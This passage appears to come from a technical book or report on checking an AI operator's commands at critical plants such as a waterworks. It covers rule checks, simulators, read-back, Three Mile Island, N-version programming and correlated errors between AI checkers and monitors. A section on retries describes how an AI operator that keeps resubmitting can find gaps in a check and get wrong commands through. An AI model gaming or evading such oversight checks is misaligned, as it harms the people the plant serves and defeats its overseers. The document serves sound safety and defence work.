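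The next check is whether the dose falls within an allowed range. The overdose passes if the program accepts anything the pump can deliver, say up to 150 litres an hour, but fails if the program accepts only the 1 to 10 litres an hour that the town has needed in past years. In the simulated network of *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), water enters with 0.4 to 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the controller may inject anything from 0 to 10,000. Such a wide range leaves a learning system free to explore, but it would catch very little as a check. Even the town's narrow range would miss the doubled dose of 4 litres an hour, because the town sometimes needs that much.

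The program also checks that the AI operator's information about the plant is current. If the flow in the main has halved since the last reading, the usual dose produces twice the usual concentration. The program can refuse any command that uses a flow reading more than two minutes old, and it can compare the plant's state when the command is sent with its state when the AI operator began to compute. A recent reading can still be wrong, as when the dirty sensor sends a new false value every second.

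The program then tries the command in a simulator, often called a *digital twin* when it receives live data from the plant. It copies the plant's present state into the simulator, applies the command, and runs the next hour in a few seconds. Du and Chan list this as future work and suggest that the simulator run in step with the plant and return a counterexample when a command fails. In the example of the wrong unit, the simulator predicts 48 milligrams per litre, so the program rejects the command.

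The result for the doubled dose depends on where the simulator gets its starting concentration. If it starts from the sensor's reading of 0.4, it predicts that twice the dose will give 0.8, and the command passes. If it calculates the current concentration from the pump rate and the flow, it gets 0.8, which doesn't match the sensor. The mismatch shows that something is wrong but not what. The sensor may be dirty, or organic matter in the water may be using up half the chlorine, in which case a larger dose is right. Someone could find out which by testing the water with a kit.

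Once a command leaves the computer, a correct value can still go to the wrong device. Electricity companies guard against this with *select-before-operate*, a procedure that common remote-control protocols support. The controller sends a message that selects a device and names the intended action. The device repeats the selection but does nothing yet. If the reply is right, the controller sends a second message to operate, which the device ignores if it differs from the selection or arrives too late. Suppose the plan is to slow the filling pump, but the AI operator selects the chlorine pump. An ordinary program can catch the mistake by comparing the device's reply with the plan. If the AI operator makes the comparison instead, it is only checking its own work again.

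The pump sends back the value it received, as a pilot repeats an instruction from air traffic control. This *read-back* reveals a number that changed on the way. It also reveals a wrong unit if the pump returns "2 litres a minute", but if the pump returns only "2", that matches the value sent and the overdose goes ahead.

The last check measures the command's effect. A flow meter on the dosing line shows almost at once how much solution is moving. A chlorine sensor ten minutes' flow down the main shows the effect on the water, and it has to be a different sensor from the one that prompted the command. The dirty sensor shows half the true value, so after the dose doubles it will show 0.8, exactly as the AI operator expected, while a clean sensor will show the true value of 1.6. By then the water is in the main, 30 minutes from the first house.

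*Grid-Agent* (2025), a system for controlling power grids, checks commands before and after they act. A program tests each action with a grid calculation, then checks afterwards whether old problems remain or new ones have appeared elsewhere, and undoes the plan if the grid has not improved. Undoing is easy there because the grid is a simulated copy, but operators of a waterworks cannot take back water that has already entered the main.

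### Rule checks on a language model's plans

Engineers have started to test the earlier part of this sequence, in which a language model proposes an action and a program accepts or rejects it. Much of the work comes from Javal Vyas, Mehmet Mercangöz and their colleagues at Imperial College London, so the results are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, first tested three models on a puzzle that needs no plant. The puzzle uses a *state machine*, which is a list of the modes a plant can be in, such as filling or draining, and the permitted changes from one mode to another. They generated 20 random state machines at each of ten sizes, the largest with 25 modes and 300 permitted changes. Each model had to find a route from a faulty mode to normal operation. A program checked each route and rejected it if any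 step was not a permitted change. The model then received the reason and could try again, up to five times. The shares below are averages over the ten sizes.

| Model | Valid at first try | Valid after up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 61% |

The first column shows what would have happened without the check. The two OpenAI models corrected every invalid plan on retry, and the whole process averaged less than five seconds at every size. Llama, a small open model, gained little. On the largest state machines, its share of valid routes rose only from 25 to 30 per cent, the process averaged 37 seconds, and most retries repeated a route that the program had already rejected, despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

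The program recognised every invalid route because it had the complete list of permitted changes. An ordinary search program could have used that list to find a valid route without a language model. Because no error could have escaped the check, the experiment provides good evidence about whether models can use a rejection, but almost none about coverage, the share of errors that a check catches.

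The second experiment in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* used two small, real laboratory heaters, one with a fan blowing on it. The model set the power of both heaters to hold their average temperature at a target. One check rejected proposals that did not bring the average closer to the target, and another rejected power settings outside 0 to 0.3 watts. GPT-3.5's average error was about a third larger than a conventional controller's on the real heaters, and about three times as large in simulation.

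The models' own forecasts were poor, which is a good reason to calculate a command's effect elsewhere. In one comparison, the model's forecast was off by 0.09 degrees after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees after 30 seconds. In some of its calculations, a model left out the heat lost to the surrounding air. Rereading the arithmetic would not have fixed this unless the model noticed the missing term, but a simulator with the full equation always includes it.

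However, this set-up had a serious gap. When the retries ran out, the system applied the best command it had, so a rejection could delay a bad command without stopping it.

### Trials in a simulated plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested commands in a simulator before applying them. They used GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on two simulated plants, with ten runs for each fault. In the first plant, a mixing unit with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump, the model had to choose the next mode and switch on the right pumps and valves. In the second, a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket, the model chose targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow, and conventional controllers handled the rest of the control.

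On the mixing unit's five faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs without retries, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41. On the reactor's three faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Runs averaged 33 to 41 seconds on the mixing unit and 43 to 52 on the reactor.

Vyas and colleagues always ran the models with validation, so its effect has to be estimated from the retries they report. When the main pump was wearing out, GPT-4o-mini got about 1 run in 10 right at the first try and 5 in 10 after retries. With a faulty sensor, it went from about 4 in 10 to 6 in 10. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, it succeeded at the first try in 4 of 10 runs and failed the other 6 despite retries. GPT-4.1-mini handled the same fault successfully in every run, with about two retries on average.

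GPT-4o-mini's failures on the mixing unit fit the distinction between slips and mistakes well. With the worn pump, the model slipped. Its plan was right, but its commands also switched on the pump that the plan was meant to avoid. Of its 184 activations, 71 were unnecessary, although it never left out a necessary one. With the faulty sensor, the model made a mistake. Its commands matched the plan exactly, but the plan used the bypass when the normal route still worked. Retries fixed about four of nine runs with the worn pump and two of six with the faulty sensor. These numbers are far too small to show that slips are easier to repair.

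A simulator can catch commands that pass a rule check but cannot work. In a reactor, for example, deposits in the cooling system can build up until the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature still rises. A lower temperature target may then be within the permitted range but impossible to reach. The remedy is to reduce the inflow so that the reaction produces less heat. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), which reports no results of its own, uses such cases to explain how to choose a check. Rules can quickly establish that a device exists and that a change of mode is permitted, but only a simulation can establish whether the plant will reach a safe state, how soon, and whether it will stay there. Because each simulation takes time, the tutorial recommends fewer retries and more precise feedback, such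 as which limit the command broke, on which device and by how much.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of results with and without a check. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a plant that makes about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour and put it through 20 scenarios of one or more faults. With only its conventional controllers and protection system, the plant stopped in 18 of them. When Llama 3.2 3B proposed actions that were checked only for whether the plant could execute them, it stopped in 13. Adding fixed rules that tested whether the evidence supported each action and whether procedures allowed it reduced this to 7. Replacing the rules with a language model as judge raised it to 15.

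Three other models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had between 5 and 8 stops with checks in place. Not many more stops could have been prevented, because in four scenarios, all with a loss of cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have kept the plant running. In such a case the plant will stop even if a check rejects every wrong command.

Most of these models are small or old. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on two power grids, with 46 cases for each, in which the grid was so short of voltage support that the standard calculation of voltages and flows no longer found a solution. The models could adjust generators' voltage settings, switch equipment that supports or lowers voltage, and change transformer settings. On the smaller grid, Claude Opus 5 repaired 47.8 per cent of the cases when it had to commit to a series of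 actions in advance, and all of them when it could try each action in a simulator. With the simulator, GPT-5.6 Sol's repair rate rose from 82.6 to 100 per cent, and its typical time per case rose from 59 to 93 seconds.

Checking accounts for only part of these gains, because one of the tools also did some of the model's searching by trying up to twelve actions in the simulator and ranking them. The evidence is also limited because each model attempted each case only once per set-up. Still, the improvement is large and suggests that strong models can make very good use of an accurate simulator.

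### When the simulator is wrong

In all the experiments on simulated plants and grids, the simulator that checked the command was also the plant, or an exact copy of it. Vyas and Mercangöz chose this deliberately, so that they could compare the checks without the effects of an inaccurate simulator. As a result, a command that passes the simulation will have the same effect on the plant, apart from noise and later disturbances. The experiments can therefore show how often an AI model finds an acceptable command, but not how often a simulator approves a command that harms a real plant, which an operator of critical controls would most like to know.

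A real simulator is likely to be least accurate in the states where the check matters most, because engineers tune it mainly with data from ordinary days, and the plant has had few others. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can test a command only against faults modelled in advance. If the main has an unnoticed leak, for example, the simulator will still show all the water reaching the town.

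An inaccurate simulator can also block the right command. Suppose heavy rain washes organic matter into the supply and three-quarters of the chlorine reacts with it. The usual dose leaves only 0.2 milligrams per litre, and the AI operator correctly proposes four times as much, 8 litres an hour. The simulator, which engineers tuned in dry weather, predicts 3.2 milligrams per litre. If the waterworks has set a limit of 2, the program rejects the command and the water stays under-treated.

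One response is to run the simulator several times with different assumptions, such as low, medium and high levels of organic matter, and to accept the command only if every run ends well. Vyas and colleagues recommend margins of this kind for use outside the laboratory. A wider range of assumptions catches more wrong commands but also rejects more right ones. In the rainstorm, it would reject the correct dose because one run would still assume clean water. The waterworks would then need to measure the water rather than run more simulations.

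### Retrying until the check passes

A rejection gives the AI operator information about the check as well as about the plant. Suppose a very dirty sensor leads the AI operator to propose a chlorine dose of 8 litres an hour when the right dose is 2. The program rejects the command and reports a predicted concentration of 3.2 against a limit of 2. The AI operator then proposes 4.9 litres, which passes because the predicted concentration is 1.96. The feedback was precise, as the tutorial recommends, and the AI operator used it sensibly. But the town still gets more than twice the chlorine it should, because the limit was only a rough proxy for the right dose.

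Repetition weakens a check even if the AI operator learns nothing from the rejections. Suppose a check has 90 per cent coverage, and an AI operator with a wrong idea of the plant produces a new wrong command each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six gets through is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47.

If attempts were independent, the first try and five retries together would reduce coverage from 90 to 53 per cent, but real attempts are not. A model that keeps repeating the same rejected command, as Llama did, will not get past a fixed rule. Models that vary their commands more are better at repairing their errors, but also at finding gaps in the check.

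There is little direct evidence for this effect. In *From Detection to Action*, a reactor run counted as a success only if the command passed the check, so the success rate could not show whether a wrong command had passed. *OperAItor* counted plant stops, which is a better measure because it does not depend on the result of the check. *RestoreBench* counts a repair as successful even if voltages remain outside the normal band of 5 per cent either side of their target, though Mansutti and colleagues report voltages separately. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a remedy for machines that process material in long rolls. Its simulator applies limits to each command and to how fast it may change, and also tests for changes that stay within every limit but make control worse.

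In *RAIL Guard* (2026), a service repeatedly rewrote language models' answers to make them pass an automatic review. Nearly 97 per cent eventually passed, but their average usefulness fell by 22 per cent. When the model that wrote the answer revised it using the reviewer's feedback instead, usefulness did not fall, but fewer answers passed. Written answers are very different from pump commands, so the study mostly shows that the outcome depends on which system makes the correction and how strongly it prioritises passing the review.

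A waterworks could keep one criterion out of the feedback and apply it only to the final command, so that the AI operator can't adjust to it. It could also treat a run of rejections as a warning that the AI operator may misunderstand the plant. The tutorial suggests stopping the retries sooner when the same kind of failure keeps recurring, then switching to a fallback that engineers have prepared.

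### When the check takes too long

The waterworks can easily wait a minute for a simulation, since overdosed water takes 40 minutes to reach the first house. A minute may be far too long for faster equipment. Vyas and colleagues consider tens of seconds acceptable for batch processes and slow supervision, and they exclude plants that must react within milliseconds.

The time to harm from a wrong command starts only when the command is sent, so checking it beforehand uses none of that time. But if an equipment fault or an earlier command has already put the plant in trouble, every second spent checking leaves less time to rescue it. *OperAItor* paused the simulated clock while the model and the checks ran, so its count of plant stops does not include any that delay would have caused.

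A decision took 12 seconds on average in the simulation, which paused for the model. On the real heaters, which kept running, it took 34 seconds on average and 73 at most. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, the real heaters kept responding to the previous command during retries, so the readings no longer matched the expected values, which led to more retries and longer delays. A slow check can therefore become even slower on a plant that is changing quickly. On such a plant, a deadline counted back from when the plant must have a command is more useful than a limit on the number of retries.

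Once a command takes effect, there is limited time to catch an error before it causes harm. If the second chlorine sensor is ten minutes downstream and takes a reading every five minutes, the overdose may go undetected for 15 minutes. That leaves 25 minutes to stop the pump and keep the water from reaching the houses. Moving the sensor closer to the pump would save time, but the chlorine might not have mixed with the water yet.

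### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. Within seconds the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close. The control system cut the power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that operated the valve, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel that was lit only when the solenoid had power went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

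The light worked as its designers intended. It showed whether the solenoid had power, and so whether the control system was sending a signal to open or close the valve, but not the valve's actual position. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactors to have a direct indication of whether such valves are open.

An AI operator could easily draw the same conclusion from a read-back. A pump that returns "2 litres an hour" has received the command, and a motor that turns at the right speed has carried it out, but if the chlorine tank is empty, the water gets no chlorine. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* separately records what the conventional controller requests, what the supervisor requests, what the protection system commands, and what finally reaches the equipment. The last two can differ, for example when the protection system correctly orders a gas vent to open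 fully but a fault holds it one-fifth open.

To confirm an effect, the program needs a prediction to compare it with. The simulator has already predicted that the chlorine at the second sensor should reach 0.8 milligrams per litre after ten minutes. Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted course with the actual one throughout a slow action. If the concentration stays at zero, the command has failed, whatever the pump has reported.

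Writing the prediction down in advance matters because people, and presumably AI operators, can explain away a surprising reading afterwards. At Three Mile Island, a temperature sensor showed that the pipe behind the relief valve was hot, as it would be with steam flowing through it. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators expected a hot pipe and took the reading as normal.

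## A second system as checker, and the errors both share

Checks against the plant use things engineers prepared in advance, such as a range, a list of devices or a simulator. A second AI system needs less preparation. It can read the AI operator's plan, take account of a weather report, and object to a command that breaks no rule. However, it may have learned from much the same data as the AI operator, and then it will tend to go wrong in the same situations. In a *shared error*, the AI operator and its check fail together from the same cause. How much a second system adds depends mostly on how common shared errors are. Software engineers argued over this forty years ago about ordinary programs, and their experiments are still the best place to start.

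### Approval, comparison and voting

In the simplest arrangement, one system acts and another approves. The approver sees the proposed command, usually with the plan and the readings behind it. It can accept the command, refuse it or send it back with a reason, but it can't operate the pump itself. Because it starts from another system's answer, it may accept a plausible command too readily, a problem Kaddour and colleagues suspected in their software reviewers.

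Two systems can instead work out the same command without seeing each other's answer, so neither can sway the other. An ordinary program then compares the results. A disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, so the plant needs a safe way to respond to one. Knight and Leveson give two early examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

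A waterworks does not have a safe fallback for every command, as a railway has in the red signal, because the town needs water. With three systems, the comparing program can follow the majority and keep the plant running when one system fails. This is somewhat less safe than using two systems and stopping the plant whenever they disagree, as Bishop (1995) calculates in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Suppose each system is free of faults with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is sure to be right if at least two of the three systems are free of faults, which has probability p²(3 − 2p). The pair is unsafe only if both systems are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)². With p = 0.9, the risk is 2.8 per cent for the vote and 1 per cent for the pair.

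Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. This is easy for a dose of chlorine, where 2.0 and 2.1 litres an hour can count as agreement. It is harder when several answers are right. Bishop's example is a junction where a railway system may hold either of two trains and let the other pass. Suppose the tank at the waterworks is running low, and the three systems propose different solutions that would each work. One proposes to speed up the filling pump, another to start the standby pump, and the third to open a link to a neighbouring reservoir. If the program takes a vote on each device, two of the three systems vote to leave each device alone, so nothing happens and the tank runs dry. The program therefore has to take votes on whole plans, or all three systems have to settle on one kind of plan first, which makes them more alike.

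The CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, avoid the difficulty by having each of their two protection computers trigger its own shutdown mechanism, without a vote between them. The two computers run different software. This works well for protection, where the only decision is whether to shut down, but an AI operator has to choose among many actions.

### A monitor that watches the whole run

Approvers and voters usually judge one command at a time. A learned monitor, such as ProbGuard, which watches AI agents, follows a whole run of actions and estimates how likely the run is to end in a violation.

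One way to build such a monitor is to sort the plant's condition at each moment into a small number of states and count, over many past or simulated runs, how often each state led to each other state. Suppose one state is "filling blind", in which the filling pump is running, the tank is nearly full, and the latest level reading is old. Ten minutes later, a fresh reading has returned the plant to normal in 70 per cent of cases, nothing has changed in 20 per cent, and the tank has overflowed in 10 per cent. If x is the probability that the tank overflows before the plant returns to normal, then

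x = 0.1 + 0.2x,

so x = 0.125. No single command has broken a rule, but the monitor can already see a risk of one in eight. It can then ask for a fresh reading, slow the pump or call a person, long before water reaches the rim.

The threshold for stepping in is a matter of judgement. If the monitor acts whenever the risk exceeds 5 per cent, it will interrupt every run that enters this state, though seven out of eight would have ended well. A threshold of 20 per cent would let every run continue, including the one in eight that ends badly.

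A monitor of this kind bases its estimates only on past runs. If none of those runs ended with a burst main, it may give that outcome a probability of zero. Its estimates also describe the AI operator that produced the runs, so they may be wrong after that operator is updated. The most serious limitation is that the monitor classifies the plant's state from the readings it receives, so a dirty chlorine sensor causes errors in both the monitor and the AI operator.

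### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and a voter takes the majority of their outputs. The case for voting is that if each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some supporters thought voting would allow the individual programs to be less reliable, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

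In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program, for a missile defence system, had to test radar reflections against fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of use, and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

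Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, when their separate failure rates would predict about two.

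The students found the same things difficult, though they had not copied from each other. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if, seen from one of the points, the other two lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of them among the 231. Knight and Leveson blame an incomplete grasp of geometry, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

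Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about seventeen. The average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the average vote among three programs failed on 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on at most 1.5 inputs in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the improvement by a factor of nearly thirty.

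### The criticisms and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students attacked the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point, somewhat heatedly, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that their own experiments had come out differently. In one at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams each wrote a flight control program, and hardly any of their faults were identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is how often programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures had looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The Los Angeles team had not tested whether its programs failed independently. A group led by David Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested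 another set of programs and found that they did not fail independently either.

The critics also objected that students had written short programs from a six-page specification, without a prescribed way of working, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. The specification was short because it let the students choose the algorithm, whereas the 64-page specification used in Los Angeles prescribed much of the design and so made the programs more alike. As for inexperience, a participant with more than ten years of professional programming had made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

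The reply is convincing on whether the failures were independent. It is less convincing on how much a better method might help, because nobody had compared two methods on the same problem. Later work gave some support to Avizienis's conjecture that a stricter process would prevent most shared faults. Bishop describes a flight control experiment with stricter rules and much more testing, in which voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 13. He attributes the result mainly to better programs that contained fewer shared faults, which means voting worked best when there were the fewest failures to catch.

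Bishop also gives a reason why the launch problem may exaggerate the effect. Its specification joins many conditions with "or", so when one condition is true, the combined result is true even if a program has computed the others wrongly. Errors in those other conditions appear only on inputs where all the correct conditions are false. These inputs are the same for every program, so two unrelated errors can surface together. Bishop's analysis suggests that this masking alone could increase joint failures tenfold or even a hundredfold, and he calls the launch problem something of a worst case. Since the observed excess was about tenfold, masking could account for much of it. But errors in plant control are masked in a similar way. If two AI systems would each mishandle a failed main pump, both errors will stay hidden until the pump fails and then appear together.

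### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why programs written separately should be expected to fail together. Take all the programs that competent teams might write from a specification. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on case x, which measures how hard the case is. A program chosen at random then fails on a random case with probability E(θ), the average difficulty. On any one case, two programs written separately do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, the probability that both fail is

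E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure rates, which would be the rate of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every case is equally hard. So even if the teams work in complete isolation, their programs will fail together more often than independent programs would, because some cases are harder than others.

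In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs that teams develop in two different ways, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

E(θ_A θ_B) = E(θ_A) × E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for A are easy for B, the two fail together less often than independent programs would. Bishop reports small examples from reactor protection software. In some pairs of faults, one program could err only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so they never failed on the same input.

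The invented self-check at the waterworks caught 80 per cent of slips and 20 per cent of mistakes. Both kinds of error were equally common, so it let through half of all wrong commands. A second system with the same strengths would add as much as running the self-check again, independently. Only 4 per cent of slips (0.2 × 0.2) but 64 per cent of mistakes (0.8 × 0.8) would get past both checks, which makes 34 per cent of all wrong commands. Multiplying the two overall rates would have given 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). The 9-point difference is the variance in difficulty, because each kind of error lies 0.3 above or below the average of 0.5, and 0.3² = 0.09.

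Suppose we replace the second system with one that has the opposite strengths, catching 20 per cent of slips and 80 per cent of mistakes. On its own, the replacement is no better, since it also lets through half of all wrong commands. But an error of either kind gets past both checks with probability 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. With one wrong command a day, that is about 58 misses a year instead of 124. A checker equally good at both kinds would need to catch 68 per cent of all errors to do as well.

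Even 34 per cent is optimistic for two similar systems. It assumes that all mistakes are equally hard, so that each system has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each one. Suppose instead that a fifth of the mistakes are obvious to both systems and the rest are invisible to both. Each system still catches 20 per cent, but the second catches none that the first missed, so together they let through 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 42 per cent of all errors. If the slips divided in the same way, the second system would catch nothing new.

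The result also depends on who may stop a command. The table uses the same invented rates and assumes that each checker wrongly objects to 1 in 100 correct commands, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Wrong commands let through | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 50% | 10 |
| Two similar checkers, either can stop a command | 34% | 20 |
| Three similar checkers, any one can stop a command | 26% | 30 |
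| Three similar checkers, two must agree to stop it | 50% | 0.3 |
| Two checkers with opposite strengths, either can stop a command | 16% | 20 |

A majority vote among three similar checkers catches no more errors overall than one checker. It lets through fewer slips, 10 per cent instead of 20, because each checker usually detects a slip. But it lets through more mistakes, 90 per cent instead of 80, because each checker usually misses a mistake and the majority outvotes the one that detects it. The vote's main benefit is that it nearly eliminates false alarms. Plant operators who want to catch mistakes should let a single objection hold up a command, but they will then need a way to handle the extra alarms.

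### The same program from AI coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models, in five coding tools from different suppliers, and asked each model for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

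Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different programming languages or suppliers did little to reduce these shared failures.

The main cause was again geometry. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like a plain mistake about geometry that models from several companies made in the same way.

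Ron and colleagues also tried every possible vote among three of the 48 programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, which they call the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But one very bad program accounts for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times, and the gain from voting looks far smaller. Voting removed errors that only one of the three programs made, but almost none of the errors they shared. Nearly a third of the votes still failed, almost all of them on about 419 inputs each, which is the number of joint failures found within each of the three languages.

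### How far AI models share their errors

An AI operator and its checker are usually models that evaluate each case as it arises, not programs written in advance. Several studies have directly compared the errors of such models.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Having the same developer raised the agreement by only about 2 points on the first set and 7 on the second, so buying the checker from another company gives less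 protection than it seems to. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different developers and had different designs.

Identical errors are the dangerous ones for a waterworks that compares two systems, because two matching wrong doses look like agreement. The study may overcount these errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and be counted as sharing an error, and this will happen most often to the best models. The study also leaves open how often both models are wrong in the first place.

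*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three language models, used as judges, with two *decision models*, which write out no reasoning and return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The decision models are so much cheaper that a plant might use one to screen every command and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. That works if the two kinds of judge err on different cases, and their different designs might suggest that they do.

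A second AI system tends to repeat the first one's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 errors about which one decision model, Jev, had been most confident when judging essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5 per cent. Using the cheap judge first and a language model for doubtful cases saved money, but with the three original language models it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. A panel of judges did not clearly help either.

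These errors were selected because they were the judges' most confident. Over all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller, at 9 to 34 points above the expected rate. Human raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors that several of them had judged, so some of these verdicts may be reasonable opinions that differ from the label. The correct dose of chlorine is less a matter of opinion than the quality of an essay. Still, the finding counts against any design that accepts confident approvals without a further check.

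*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study tested 18 models on whether they could tell if long pieces of AI work met specific requirements, and checked their verdicts against careful human labels. Some items were research reports and others were full records of a coding agent's actions, which come closer to what a monitor at a plant would read. The errors of three of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on the reports and 20.6 per cent on the coding records. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was too strict and treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

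Models can have a low overlap in errors without erring independently, because models that are seldom wrong would rarely err together by chance. Suppose the overlap is the number of errors two models share, divided by the number either makes. On the coding records, the three models' scores correspond to an error rate of roughly 13 per cent, at which independent errors would overlap by about 7 per cent. An overlap of 20.6 per cent means that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about a third of the time, instead of 13 per cent of the time. The models share errors two or three times as often as they would by chance, but a second model would still correct about two-thirds of the first one's errors.

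The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. A second model from another family is a useful checker, and probably much more useful than a second copy of the first, because models readily accept their own errors, but it will help least with the errors that look most certain.

Peng and colleagues' results also suggest how often a model that vets an agent's actions would miss errors and raise false alarms. Their score averages the percentage of met requirements that a model recognises as met and the percentage of unmet ones it recognises as unmet. The best model on the coding records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, and human annotators averaged 90.5. If a checker with GPT-5.4's score were equally accurate on both kinds, it would catch 89 per cent of wrong commands at the waterworks, but it would also stop about 106 correct commands a day. A plant might get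 better results, because single commands are shorter than the coding records, which average nearly 50,000 *tokens* (the word fragments that models read). Asking about one requirement at a time could also help, because every model tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points, when a single request about a coding record contained four or five requirements.

### Better AI operators make errors that are harder to spot

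The problem may not shrink as models improve, because checkers tend to miss more of the errors that stronger models make. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had every model check the solutions of all 15. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, which may have widened the gap, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

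The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made visible slips in calculation. The stronger ones tended to overlook a case early and reason correctly from there, so their solutions were consistent but wrong. In the terms used for the waterworks, better models make fewer slips, and a larger share of their remaining errors are mistakes. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents checked their own work.

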